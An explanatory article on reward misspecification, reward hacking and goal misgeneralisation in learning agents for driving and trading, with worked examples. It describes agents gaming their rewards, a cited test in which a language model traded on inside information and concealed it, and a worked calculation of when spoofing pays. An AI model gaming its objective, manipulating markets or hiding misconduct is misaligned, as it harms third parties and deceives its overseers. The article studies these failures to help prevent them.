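# Goals, training and limits on learning for autonomous agents in finance and driving

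## Learning agents, their objectives and how the two come apart

A learning agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action, and adjusts its behaviour to improve a numerical score. In finance, these agents decide when to buy and sell, or break a large order into small pieces to get a good price. In transport, they steer, brake and change lanes. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves by trial and error, using the scores it receives.

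The measure people write for an agent usually covers only part of what they want. They want a car that gets its passengers home without endangering or obstructing anyone, and a trading program that earns money without damaging the market it trades in. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists autonomous vehicles and algorithmic trading among the settings where a gap between the written measure and the intended goal could be catastrophic. The gap can arise because the measure is wrong, because the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct measure, or because several agents that each behave as trained produce a bad result together.

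### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Suppose a fund uses a program to sell two blocks of shares before the market closes. Each minute the program observes the state, s, which consists of how many blocks remain and whether many or few buyers are waiting. It then chooses an action, a, which is either to sell one block or to wait. After each action, the reward function gives the program a number called the reward, r. The reward for a sale is the number of cents per share above the fund's lowest acceptable price, and the reward for waiting is zero. The policy, π, is the rule that the program uses to choose an action in each state. This rule may involve chance, as in "with many buyers waiting, sell with probability 0.8".

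Training aims at the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, two cents now and five cents a minute later have a discounted total of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 cents. A policy's value, J(π), is the average discounted total it earns.

Q-learning, one of the classic training methods, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The entry estimates the discounted total that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

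Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose two blocks remain, many buyers are waiting, and the table holds 4 for "sell". The agent sells and earns 2. Now one block remains, few buyers are waiting, and the table holds 1 for "sell" and 5 for "wait". The higher value is 5, so the estimate from this sale is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, which is 2.5 more than the table held. With α = 0.1, the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to 4.25. After many thousands of such corrections, the agent can take the action with the highest entry.

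To fill in the table well, the agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, which researchers call exploration. A car with cameras meets far more states than any table could list, so engineers replace the table with a neural network that estimates the entries. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), covers the field's development from tables to neural networks. With either method, the fund's wishes reach the program only through the number r.

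### Reward misspecification

A reward function is misspecified when it ranks some behaviour differently from the intended goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides the best-studied driving case, a simulated highway that cars join from an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a learning agent set the acceleration of the rest. The intended goal was short journeys, but the reward used average speed as a proxy. Agents with small neural networks merged, slowing the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. The cars already on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

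In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) scored policies in a traffic simulator by a true reward that reflects commute time, where numbers closer to zero are better. A policy modelled on human driving scored about −2,280, while one trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −930, so the agent was able to learn the task well.

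Rewarding speed instead of journey time measures the wrong quantity. Pan and colleagues also tried rewards that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, such as by penalizing lane changes too little, and one that monitored speed only near the merge. They tested nine flawed rewards across traffic, a pandemic simulator, an Atari game and insulin dosing, and five lowered true performance. Because the researchers planted the flaws, that proportion doesn't estimate how often engineers make such mistakes in practice. The more transferable finding is that in four of the cases performance collapsed suddenly as the network grew. Finding no problems in a weaker agent is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one trained on the same reward will have none.

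A hypothetical trading agent is rewarded for the daily change in the value of its account at closing prices, and it owns a large position in a share that few people trade. Buying a little more in the last minute raises the closing price, and with it the recorded value of the whole position. The agent earns a high reward, though nobody would pay that price the next morning. Spoofing, which means moving the price by placing orders one intends to cancel, can increase a profit-based reward in much the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test in which a language model, told to act as a stock trader in a simulated company, traded on inside information and then tried to cover it up. The profit motive there came from instructions and a contrived setting, so the test is at best loosely related to the reward problem.

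### Why an exact reward is so hard to write

One might hope that careful designers could leave out the details and still have a reward that is safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues made that hope precise. Call the written reward the proxy, and the reward that would capture the intended goal the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

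A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Reward hacking is the behaviour that results when training makes such a change.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (true worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true worth 2). A proxy that treats rooms of different worth as equal can also be safe or hackable. It is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

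The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, which leaves only eight policies. The condition for an unhackable proxy is much stricter when an agent can choose its actions with any probability. The proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must rank all policies as equal. To calculate a policy's value, we count how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted, then multiply each count by the reward for that pair and add up the results. If we plot all policies by these counts, the value under a given reward function rises steadily in one direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise in exactly the same direction, some direction increases one and decreases the other. Because the agent can shift its probabilities by any small amount, there is always a nearby policy in that direction. Considering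 only policies that already do nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help, since those also fill a solid region of the plot.

A robotaxi's reward that omits noise at night, for example, is hackable even if it gets everything else right, because some change of route would save the passenger a second but wake people who live along the way.

This should worry a designer less than the theorem first suggests. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts any pair of misranked policies, including ones no training run would ever reach, and trivial losses as well as disasters. They also wrote in 2022 that care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues presented 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, and they argue that large modern models have not eliminated the problem and can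 make it worse. Because researchers picked these anecdotes for being striking, they cannot show how common the problem is.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a definition closer to how engineers work. A designer picks average speed as a proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journey times in ordinary human traffic. They therefore require only that a proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under some base policy, such as human driving. Hacking occurs when the agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the correlation in human traffic doesn't show what happens to the true reward when a car parks there.

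The definition suggests penalising the agent for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the researchers' preferred form of this penalty brought the true reward to −1,150, about twice as good as the human-like policy. But they chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this is impossible when the true reward is unknown. Liu, Sun and Zheng's method trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation, so its users must guess the correlation instead. Both methods protect against reward hacking by limiting how far a learned policy may stray from familiar behaviour.

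### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, dodging enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

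Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that merely fitted the training cases. The agent's skill makes this dangerous. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe each one. It did worse than an agent that did nothing, which would have scored around zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a more accurate internal model of the world can make the problem worse, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

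A driving agent might be trained in a city where the car in front nearly always stops at red lights. Even if the reward correctly penalises running a red light, copying the car ahead would earn almost as much as obeying the light. The agent could therefore learn to copy the car ahead, and would follow it through a red light. Similarly, a trading agent might be rewarded for the price it obtains when selling large orders. If heavy trading in its training data meant plenty of willing buyers, it could learn to sell whenever volume was high. In a panic, volume is high because everyone is selling, so the agent would sell faster as prices fell.

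Engineers can tell this fault from a misspecified reward by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. The car parked on the on-ramp scores well, so its reward needs repair, whereas the agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, which means that its reward was fine and its training cases were too uniform. More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. More variation was needed in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, because the agent kept heading for the top right corner until the region where the cheese could appear had become quite large. The researchers knew which feature to vary in both games, but a bank or a carmaker often will not know this.

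### Bad results from agents that each do as trained

Two merging cars that are each penalised heavily for collisions may both keep giving way, so that traffic backs up on the ramp behind them, even though neither car's goal is faulty for its own journey. The evidence for this in driving is mostly indirect and comes from what designers add to prevent it. *Z-Merge* (2025), a design in which many learning cars join a highway, penalises lengthening queues. It also adds a penalty that grows as a car nears the end of the acceleration lane, to keep cars from stopping there. *RACE-SM* (2024) studies a single learning car among simulated human drivers and concludes that an agent trained without regard to those drivers' goals may have few collisions and still be unsafe to deploy. When its reward included the other drivers' interests, the agent merged at an average of 24.1 metres per second in medium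 traffic, on a road that cars entered at 26, so taking those interests into account slowed it only slightly.

Suppose fifty funds each train a trading agent to sell when losses pass a limit, and each limit is prudent for the fund that sets it. When prices slip, the first agent sells, and its market impact (the price change its own orders cause) pushes the next fund past its limit. The market may then fall a long way on very little news. Learning agents can also produce a bad joint result without a crash, by competing less with each other so that they all profit, which economists call tacit collusion.

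Conceptually, the cascade can fairly be called another case of reward misspecification, in which the designers left out everyone else. It needs a different fix in practice, because no fund can prevent it by correcting its own reward, and a test of one agent alone will never show it.

### Learning before release and in service

How much harm any of these faults does depends on when the agent learns. In offline training, it learns before release, from stored data or in a simulator, and its mistakes have no effect on the real world. In live learning, its policy keeps changing in service, based on the results of its real actions. With a frozen policy, the agent still reacts to what it observes, but the policy stays the same until engineers replace it with a new, tested version under whatever rules govern such updates.

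Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned live, earning reward by chopping trees in a simulated world that nobody reset after a failure. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left, so the intended behaviour was to chop sparingly. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping more was always better. By the time it became good at it, it had usually destroyed every tree, and it then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to chop sparingly. In a variant where trees could not grow back from nothing, the forest never returned. A stock exchange differs greatly from a simulated forest, but a large trading agent that learns live also changes the market it learns from.

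Freezing the policy prevents that kind of drift but does not fix faults already present at release. The agent that ran past the coin, for example, was no longer learning. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The protection this gives depends on how good the validation is, and validation is harder in some fields than in others.

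### Trading and driving compared

| | Trading | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Milliseconds to minutes; can spread across markets through prices | Seconds; local, but a whole fleet may share the same fault |
| Who bears it | The firm first, then clients, trading partners and other investors | Passengers, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Do opponents adapt? | Yes; rivals profit from finding a weakness | Seldom with hostile intent, though people learn how the cars behave |
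| Quality of simulators | Weak on market impact; recorded prices do not respond to the agent's orders | Good on vehicle physics, weaker on how people react |
| Clarity of the law | Detailed bans on manipulation, which often turn on a trader's intent | Detailed traffic rules, written for human drivers; liability varies by country |

The rows on opponents and simulators are related. A driving simulator can improve year by year because the world it models changes fairly slowly. A trading simulator has to imitate competitors who will change their behaviour once the agent appears, so a good result in simulation becomes outdated sooner. Losses in driving are harder to remedy because they can include deaths, whereas a firm can often repay lost money.

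Finance and driving are both high-stakes in that they involve rare, large losses that fall on third parties and often cannot be undone. An ordinary losing week at a trading firm does not qualify, however much it hurts the firm. Rarity matters because reinforcement learning works with averages. If a habit earns an agent an extra 0.02 per step but causes a loss of 10,000 once in a million steps, the loss averages only 0.01 per step, so training favours the habit even if the reward function counts the loss in full. In a training run of 100,000 steps, there is about a 90% chance that the loss never occurs, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. A loss that falls on a stranger counts in training only if a designer has included it in the reward function. If the loss is also irreversible, an agent that first learns about it in service does so only after a stranger has been permanently harmed.

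## Writing a reward function for driving

A driving reward usually adds up several terms, one for each thing the designers want or fear. At every time step the agent might receive

r = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × discomfort − w₄ × distance from lane centre − w₅ × rule broken

Progress is the distance covered along the route since the last step, and collision is 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise. Discomfort usually means hard braking or sharp steering. The weights w₁ to w₅ determine how the agent trades one term against another. If a metre of progress adds 1 to the reward and crossing a solid line subtracts 20, the agent will learn to cross the line whenever doing so gains it more than 20 metres of progress. The designers set this trade-off when they chose the two numbers, though they may never have considered it.

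### What published rewards trade away

Many published reward functions for driving contain surprising trade-offs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout gives up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision, so 0.2 seconds at the highest-scoring speed offsets a crash. Liang and colleagues (2018) subtract 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the opposite lane. Swerving into an empty lane for one second to avoid a pedestrian therefore loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting them.

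These agents avoid crashing mainly because a crash ends the training drive, and the agent loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that much of this research uses, gives 1 point per metre and, by Knox and colleagues' calculation, subtracts only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a route of one kilometre, a car that arrives scores 1,003, a car that crashes halfway scores 501, and a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid crashing once it is on the road, but it never has a reason to stay parked, however badly it drives.

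The other reward terms can also cause problems. Wang and colleagues (2020) give 100 for arriving, −50 for a collision or for running out of time, and −10 for running a red light, which also ends the drive. Under these values, an agent that is too late to arrive scores better by running the light than by waiting lawfully. Average progress doesn't capture everything passengers care about either. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, but hardly any passenger would choose the taxi that stops halfway.

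### How large the collision penalty would have to be

Suppose an agent earns +1 per kilometre driven, −100 per collision and 0 for standing still. If it has p collisions per kilometre, it earns 1 − 100p per kilometre on average, so it prefers driving to standing still at any rate below one collision per 100 km. At that rate, someone who drove 15,000 km a year would crash 150 times a year. In general, the break-even number of kilometres per collision is the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre.

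Most published rewards are less tidy, but a similar calculation works if one knows the scores of three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to cross intersections, some of them with a blocked view. Under their reward the three drives score 0.8, −10.1 and −1. If the agent succeeds with probability p, driving and standing still are equally good when

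−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835. The agent therefore gains by setting off even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six. Since each crossing is only about 20 metres long, that comes to one collision every 0.11 km. The strictest reward that Knox and colleagues found, by Cai and colleagues (2019), breaks even at 1.02 km per collision.

For comparison, they estimated crash rates for human drivers in the United States. A policy that barely met Cai and colleagues' standard would crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, who would drive roughly 2,000 km per collision. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would drive about 75,000 km for each crash that the police record. That distance comes from multiplying rounded numbers, so only its order of magnitude is reliable. A simulator also counts scrapes that nobody would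 report. Still, if an agent earns +1 per kilometre, the penalty would have to be −75,000 instead of −100 for it to break even at the sober teenager's crash rate. Matching an experienced driver would take a larger penalty, because drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more per kilometre than any other age group in the comparison.

A penalty of that size is hard to learn from. Early in training, the problem is that the agent crashes too often. A new agent that hits something every kilometre loses about 75,000 points per kilometre, so the quickest way to raise its score is to stop moving. It may then never drive enough to get better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

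Later in training, the agent crashes too rarely to learn much from collisions. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger recent training runs, which used 300 million steps of simulated driving in CARLA. At ten steps a second and the trained agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, that is about 137,000 km. Over that distance, an agent as safe as the sober teenager would have about two collisions and one twice as dangerous would have about four, a difference small enough that chance alone often produces it. Measuring a collision rate to within about 10% takes around 100 collisions, or 7.5 million km at the teenager's rate. Simulators can help by staging hazards. The test routes in *CaRL* are one to two kilometres long, and each contains between 5 and 21 dangerous situations. Self-play, in which copies of an agent share the road, could also produce close calls.

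### Eight checks on a reward function

The break-even distance is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function. Failing one of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the published driving rewards did |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly include hints, and 2 more arguably do; none of the 8 examined closely discusses a guarantee |
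| 2. Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rank a drive that crashes halfway above a parked car |
| 3. Does it accept only as much risk as people would? | 9 of 9 accept more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old has |
| 4. Can the agent learn to exploit a loophole? | No blatant catastrophe; one milder case |
| 5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| 6. Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
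| 7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 whose designers described their process |
| 8. Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

One of the nine rewards in the second and third rows comes from a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant. All nine come from research papers published no later than 2020, so we can't use the counts to infer how carmakers write their rewards now. But the counts are lopsided enough that a few disputed cases would hardly matter.

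A reward that leaves out passengers' comfort fails the fifth check because it gives the agent no reason to brake gently. A reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs fails the sixth because it counts damage to the car twice.

The seventh check concerns designers who train an agent, watch it drive, adjust the reward weights and repeat until they are satisfied. Weights chosen this way suit one learning algorithm and one length of training, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched. In Pan and colleagues' highway experiments, a designer who tuned the weights by watching the smaller networks would have seen nothing to fix, because only the larger ones stopped on the ramp.

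### Hints that cannot change the best policy

The result of a drive often becomes clear only at the end, thousands of steps after the decisions that caused it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), a survey of about 100 papers that use CARLA, still lists this problem, known as sparse rewards, as unsolved. Designers therefore add hints by rewarding the agent for keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each of these is usually, but not always, good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

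In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of hint that avoids this problem, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number for how promising it looks. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole drive through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

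[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the designer sets the potential to zero once a drive has ended, the last term is also zero, and the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the drive began, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

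Let Φ be the number of kilometres completed, with no discounting. An agent gains 1 point for driving forward a kilometre and loses it if it circles back to where it started, so it cannot profit from driving in circles. If it crashes after five kilometres, the potential drops from 5 to 0 and it loses the 5 points it had collected. A plain bonus of 1 per kilometre lets the agent keep those points, which is why so many published rewards give a crash a higher score than staying parked. With the potential, the agent still gets feedback on its progress every kilometre instead of only on arrival.

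Rewards for being in a certain state, rather than for moving towards a better one, don't cancel in this way. Jaeger and colleagues found an example when they retrained Roach, a popular driving agent whose reward has separate terms for speed, position and heading. The speed term rewards the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some agents learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red, collecting reward at every step. Most eventually stopped doing this, but even the fully trained agents slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably because this made them more likely to catch a red one.

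Potential-based shaping can't repair a reward that measures the wrong thing, because it preserves the best policy under whatever reward the designer started with.

### A simpler reward and much more training

Jaeger and colleagues took a different way out and removed nearly all the hints. In their design the agent earns points only for completing its route:

reward = (percentage of route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

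Each penalty factor is normally 1 and falls below 1 while the agent breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1 from the reward. A route offers only 100 points in total, so the agent can't keep collecting reward by waiting at a light.

They compared the simple reward with Roach's using CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The result depended on the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the learning algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the network. With 256 steps, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 and the simple reward to 21, so the hints in Roach's reward helped. With 1,024 steps, the simple reward reached 38 and Roach's fell to 2. On many routes the agent trained on Roach's reward had learned not to drive, because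 a stationary car keeps a perfect position and heading.

This failure differs from the one on the highway ramp, although both appeared when researchers scaled up. The cars on the ramp received more of their training reward by staying parked. The stationary agents in CARLA could have received more by driving, but they got stuck before learning this. Their reward specified the right goal but misdirected the search for it.

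Larger mini-batches let many simulators run at once, and after 300 million steps of training, the agent with the simple reward reached a driving score of 64. Roach, trained with its original settings, scored 22. A planner built from hand-written rules scored 73, but it received advance information about which hazard was coming. In a second simulator, nuPlan, which replays recorded traffic, the agent scored about 91 out of 100, close to the best rule-based planner's 92 to 93. nuPlan keeps running after the car has finished its route, so the researchers had to add a small bonus to the reward for every further moment without an accident.

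All of this happened in simulation, with perfect knowledge of where everything was, at speeds up to 80 km/h, and in towns the agent had trained in. The simple reward also fails the second of Knox and colleagues' checks. A drive that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that never sets off earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small on purpose so that a beginner would not learn to stay parked, and a complete drive without any infraction still earns the highest score. But no real agent drives perfectly, and somebody has to decide whether an imperfect one should be on the road. A score used for that decision should rank the parked car above the one that crashes. A reward that works well in training can therefore be useless as a standard for release, so a developer needs a release standard as well as a training reward.

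### Repairing a reward from people's judgements

A designer who can't write the right reward may still recognise bad driving when they see it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes preference-based reward repair, a method that uses such judgements to correct a flawed reward. An agent first trains on the designer's reward. A person then compares its drives with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers, and picks the better drive in each pair. A neural network learns a correction from these choices, and the agent trains again on the sum of the original reward and the correction.

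The network is trained on the assumption that a person's choice is more predictable when the difference in total reward is larger. If one drive scores 2 points more than another, for instance, the person should prefer it about 88% of the time. Many corrections would fit the same choices, so training also favors corrections that stay near zero where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favors corrections that lower the worse drive's score and leave the better drive's score unchanged. On the highway ramp, this means subtracting points for parking. Without these two additions, the corrected reward scored the reference policy's mediocre driving too highly.

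The researchers tested the method on four of the tasks that Pan and colleagues used, including the ramp, with three training runs for each method. In every task, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference. In three of the four, it beat every other method by a statistically significant margin at some stage. In the traffic task, after two rounds of repair, it did only about as well as learning a reward from scratch from people's choices, although no other method outperformed it later. In the insulin-dosing task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every flaw.

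A program, not people, made the choices in these tests by consulting the true reward, with some random error. Human judges would be slower and less consistent, and they can only object to what they see. A car parked on a ramp is obvious in any recording, but a habit that causes one crash in 75,000 km would almost never show up in the drives that people compare.

The robust method of Liu and colleagues trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. It needs no judges, but the assumed correlation determines how cautious the agent will be. At 0.9, the penalty for straying from the reference policy has about half as much weight as the written reward, and at 0.5 it has about 1.7 times as much. One version of the method also shows the designer which features the worst-case reward would penalize, and these at least suggest where the written reward is most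 likely to fail.

### A goal that broke the law on purpose

Unlike the designers in the examples so far, Tesla's engineers intended the behaviour that led the company to recall 53,822 cars in the United States in early 2022. According to the recall report Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the country's vehicle safety regulator, a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could take a car past an all-way stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). American traffic law requires a full stop. The software did this only on slower roads, and only if it detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. Tesla knew of no crash that the feature had caused, and it switched the feature off with a software update.

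Many drivers roll through empty junctions, and a passenger in a hurry may like a car that does the same. An agent that imitated human drivers could pick up the habit, and a reward corrected using drivers' preferences might bring it back after engineers had removed it. The checks in the table might not catch it, because they compare a reward with what people want.

Penalizing a driving agent by the amount the law would is not enough to make it obey traffic rules. Knox and colleagues consider such a reward term and point out that fines, hours lost in court and time in prison have no common unit. A more basic difficulty is that the expected penalty is small when offenders are rarely caught. If the police caught one rolling stop in 20,000 and the fine was $200, the expected cost would be one cent, and the agent would roll through whenever saving a few seconds was worth more than that. Some designers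 therefore rank traffic rules above the reward, so that no amount of progress can justify a violation.

### Who should decide how cautious a car is

Caution and progress conflict, even between good drivers. On the CARLA routes, Jaeger and colleagues' agent drove 31% faster than the rule-based planner and collided with other vehicles twice as often, though CARLA also counts collisions in which another car hits the agent from behind. The planner violated CARLA's minimum speed 4.5 times as often. CARLA's designers determined which of the two counted as better when they chose how much each infraction would reduce the driving score.

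Passengers and the company benefit from faster trips, while much of the added risk falls on pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to it. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, as governments already do when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a passenger would pay 50 cents to arrive a minute earlier, the car could add a risk of about 1 in 23 million of killing someone for each minute saved. This method makes the trade-off visible, which is an advantage over weights that a designer adjusted until the car's driving looked right. But it doesn't justify making a pedestrian bear the risk so that a passenger can save time.

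For this reason, a company should not decide alone how to balance its customers' interests against everyone else's. A public authority is better placed to set the minimum level of safety and require cars to follow traffic rules. Within those limits, the company and its passengers can reasonably choose how briskly the car accelerates or how often it overtakes. The authority can set a standard for how the finished car drives, without writing a reward function, and let engineers train with whatever reward weights meet it.

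The standard then needs as much care as a reward, since companies will aim for it. California requires developers to report every collision and how often the automated system disengages or a safety driver takes over. Safety drivers who take over early reduce collisions but increase the number of takeovers. A company judged on takeovers alone could improve its record by telling its safety drivers to wait longer.

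## Writing an objective for trading

Most of what a trading firm wants is already measured in money, so its designers don't have to weigh distance travelled against damage to the car, as designers of driving agents do. But a firm's account records only its own gains and losses. An objective based on the account leaves out a trade's effects on everyone else and counts breaking the law only once the firm pays a fine.

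### Execution cost, profit and risk

Some agents carry out a decision that somebody else has made, such as selling 1,000 shares before noon. Designers usually score these execution agents by comparing the money they raise with the value of the shares when the order arrived:

cost = N × p₀ − (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)

Here N is the number of shares to sell, p₀ is the starting price, and the agent sells n₁ shares at price p₁, n₂ at p₂ and so on. If the price starts at 50.00 and the agent sells 600 shares at 49.98 and 400 at 49.95, it raises 49,968, so the cost is 32. This cost includes both the agent's own market impact and any price movement that would have happened anyway, so it takes many orders to tell a skilful agent from a lucky one.

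An agent that decides for itself what to trade needs an objective that rewards profit without encouraging wild bets. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, study a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between its two prices, known as the spread. Its reward at each step is

r = change in wealth − α × q²

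where q is the inventory, meaning the number of units the firm holds or owes, and α sets how strongly the firm dislikes that exposure. With α = 0.01, holding 10 units costs 1 per step and holding 20 costs 4. Other designers subtract a multiple of the variance of profit, so that of two agents with the same average profit, the steadier one scores higher.

Both penalties protect the firm, but the variance penalty protects it only against dangers that appear in the data. A strategy that earns 1 every day until it loses 5,000 in a crash has zero variance in a record without a crash. The inventory penalty works better here because it penalizes the agent for exposure even if that exposure has never caused a loss. Neither penalty accounts for the traders on the other side of the deal or for whether the deal was legal.

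Legal compliance is hard to build into a trading objective. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that risk penalties suit harm that designers can measure immediately. Many financial regulations, however, refer to intent and need interpretation, and punishment may come years after the trade. A violation can also consist of several actions that are each acceptable on their own.

### When a false order pays

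A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. An order fills when another trader accepts it, and its owner can cancel it until then. Many traders read the book for hints about where the price is heading, and spoofing exploits this habit.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 shares to sell. It places a buy order for 10,000 shares that it doesn't want, other traders take this as a sign of demand, and the price rises by 0.02. The agent sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the false order, gaining 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. The danger is that the false order fills before the agent can cancel it. The agent then owns 10,000 shares that lose 0.02 each when the apparent demand disappears, which costs it 200. If the chance of this is p, and the agent keeps its 20 either way, the average gain is

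20 − 200p

so spoofing pays whenever p is below 10%. The execution-cost formula above doesn't even count the loss of 200, because it covers only the 1,000 shares in the original order. An agent trained on that formula alone would gain from spoofing at any value of p.

Now suppose that each attempt has a chance c of leading to a fine F. The average gain falls to 20 − 200p − cF, and spoofing pays only if

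p < (20 − cF) / 200

With a fine of 100,000 and a chance of 1 in 10,000, cF is 10 and the threshold drops to 5%. A fine of 200,000 would make spoofing unprofitable at any p. Byrd notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US futures markets, resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. At $20 a time, a firm would have to spoof 46 million times to earn that back. But regulators don't fine an agent training in a simulator, so the threat of a fine affects what it learns only if the designer includes cF in the reward. Nobody knows c precisely.

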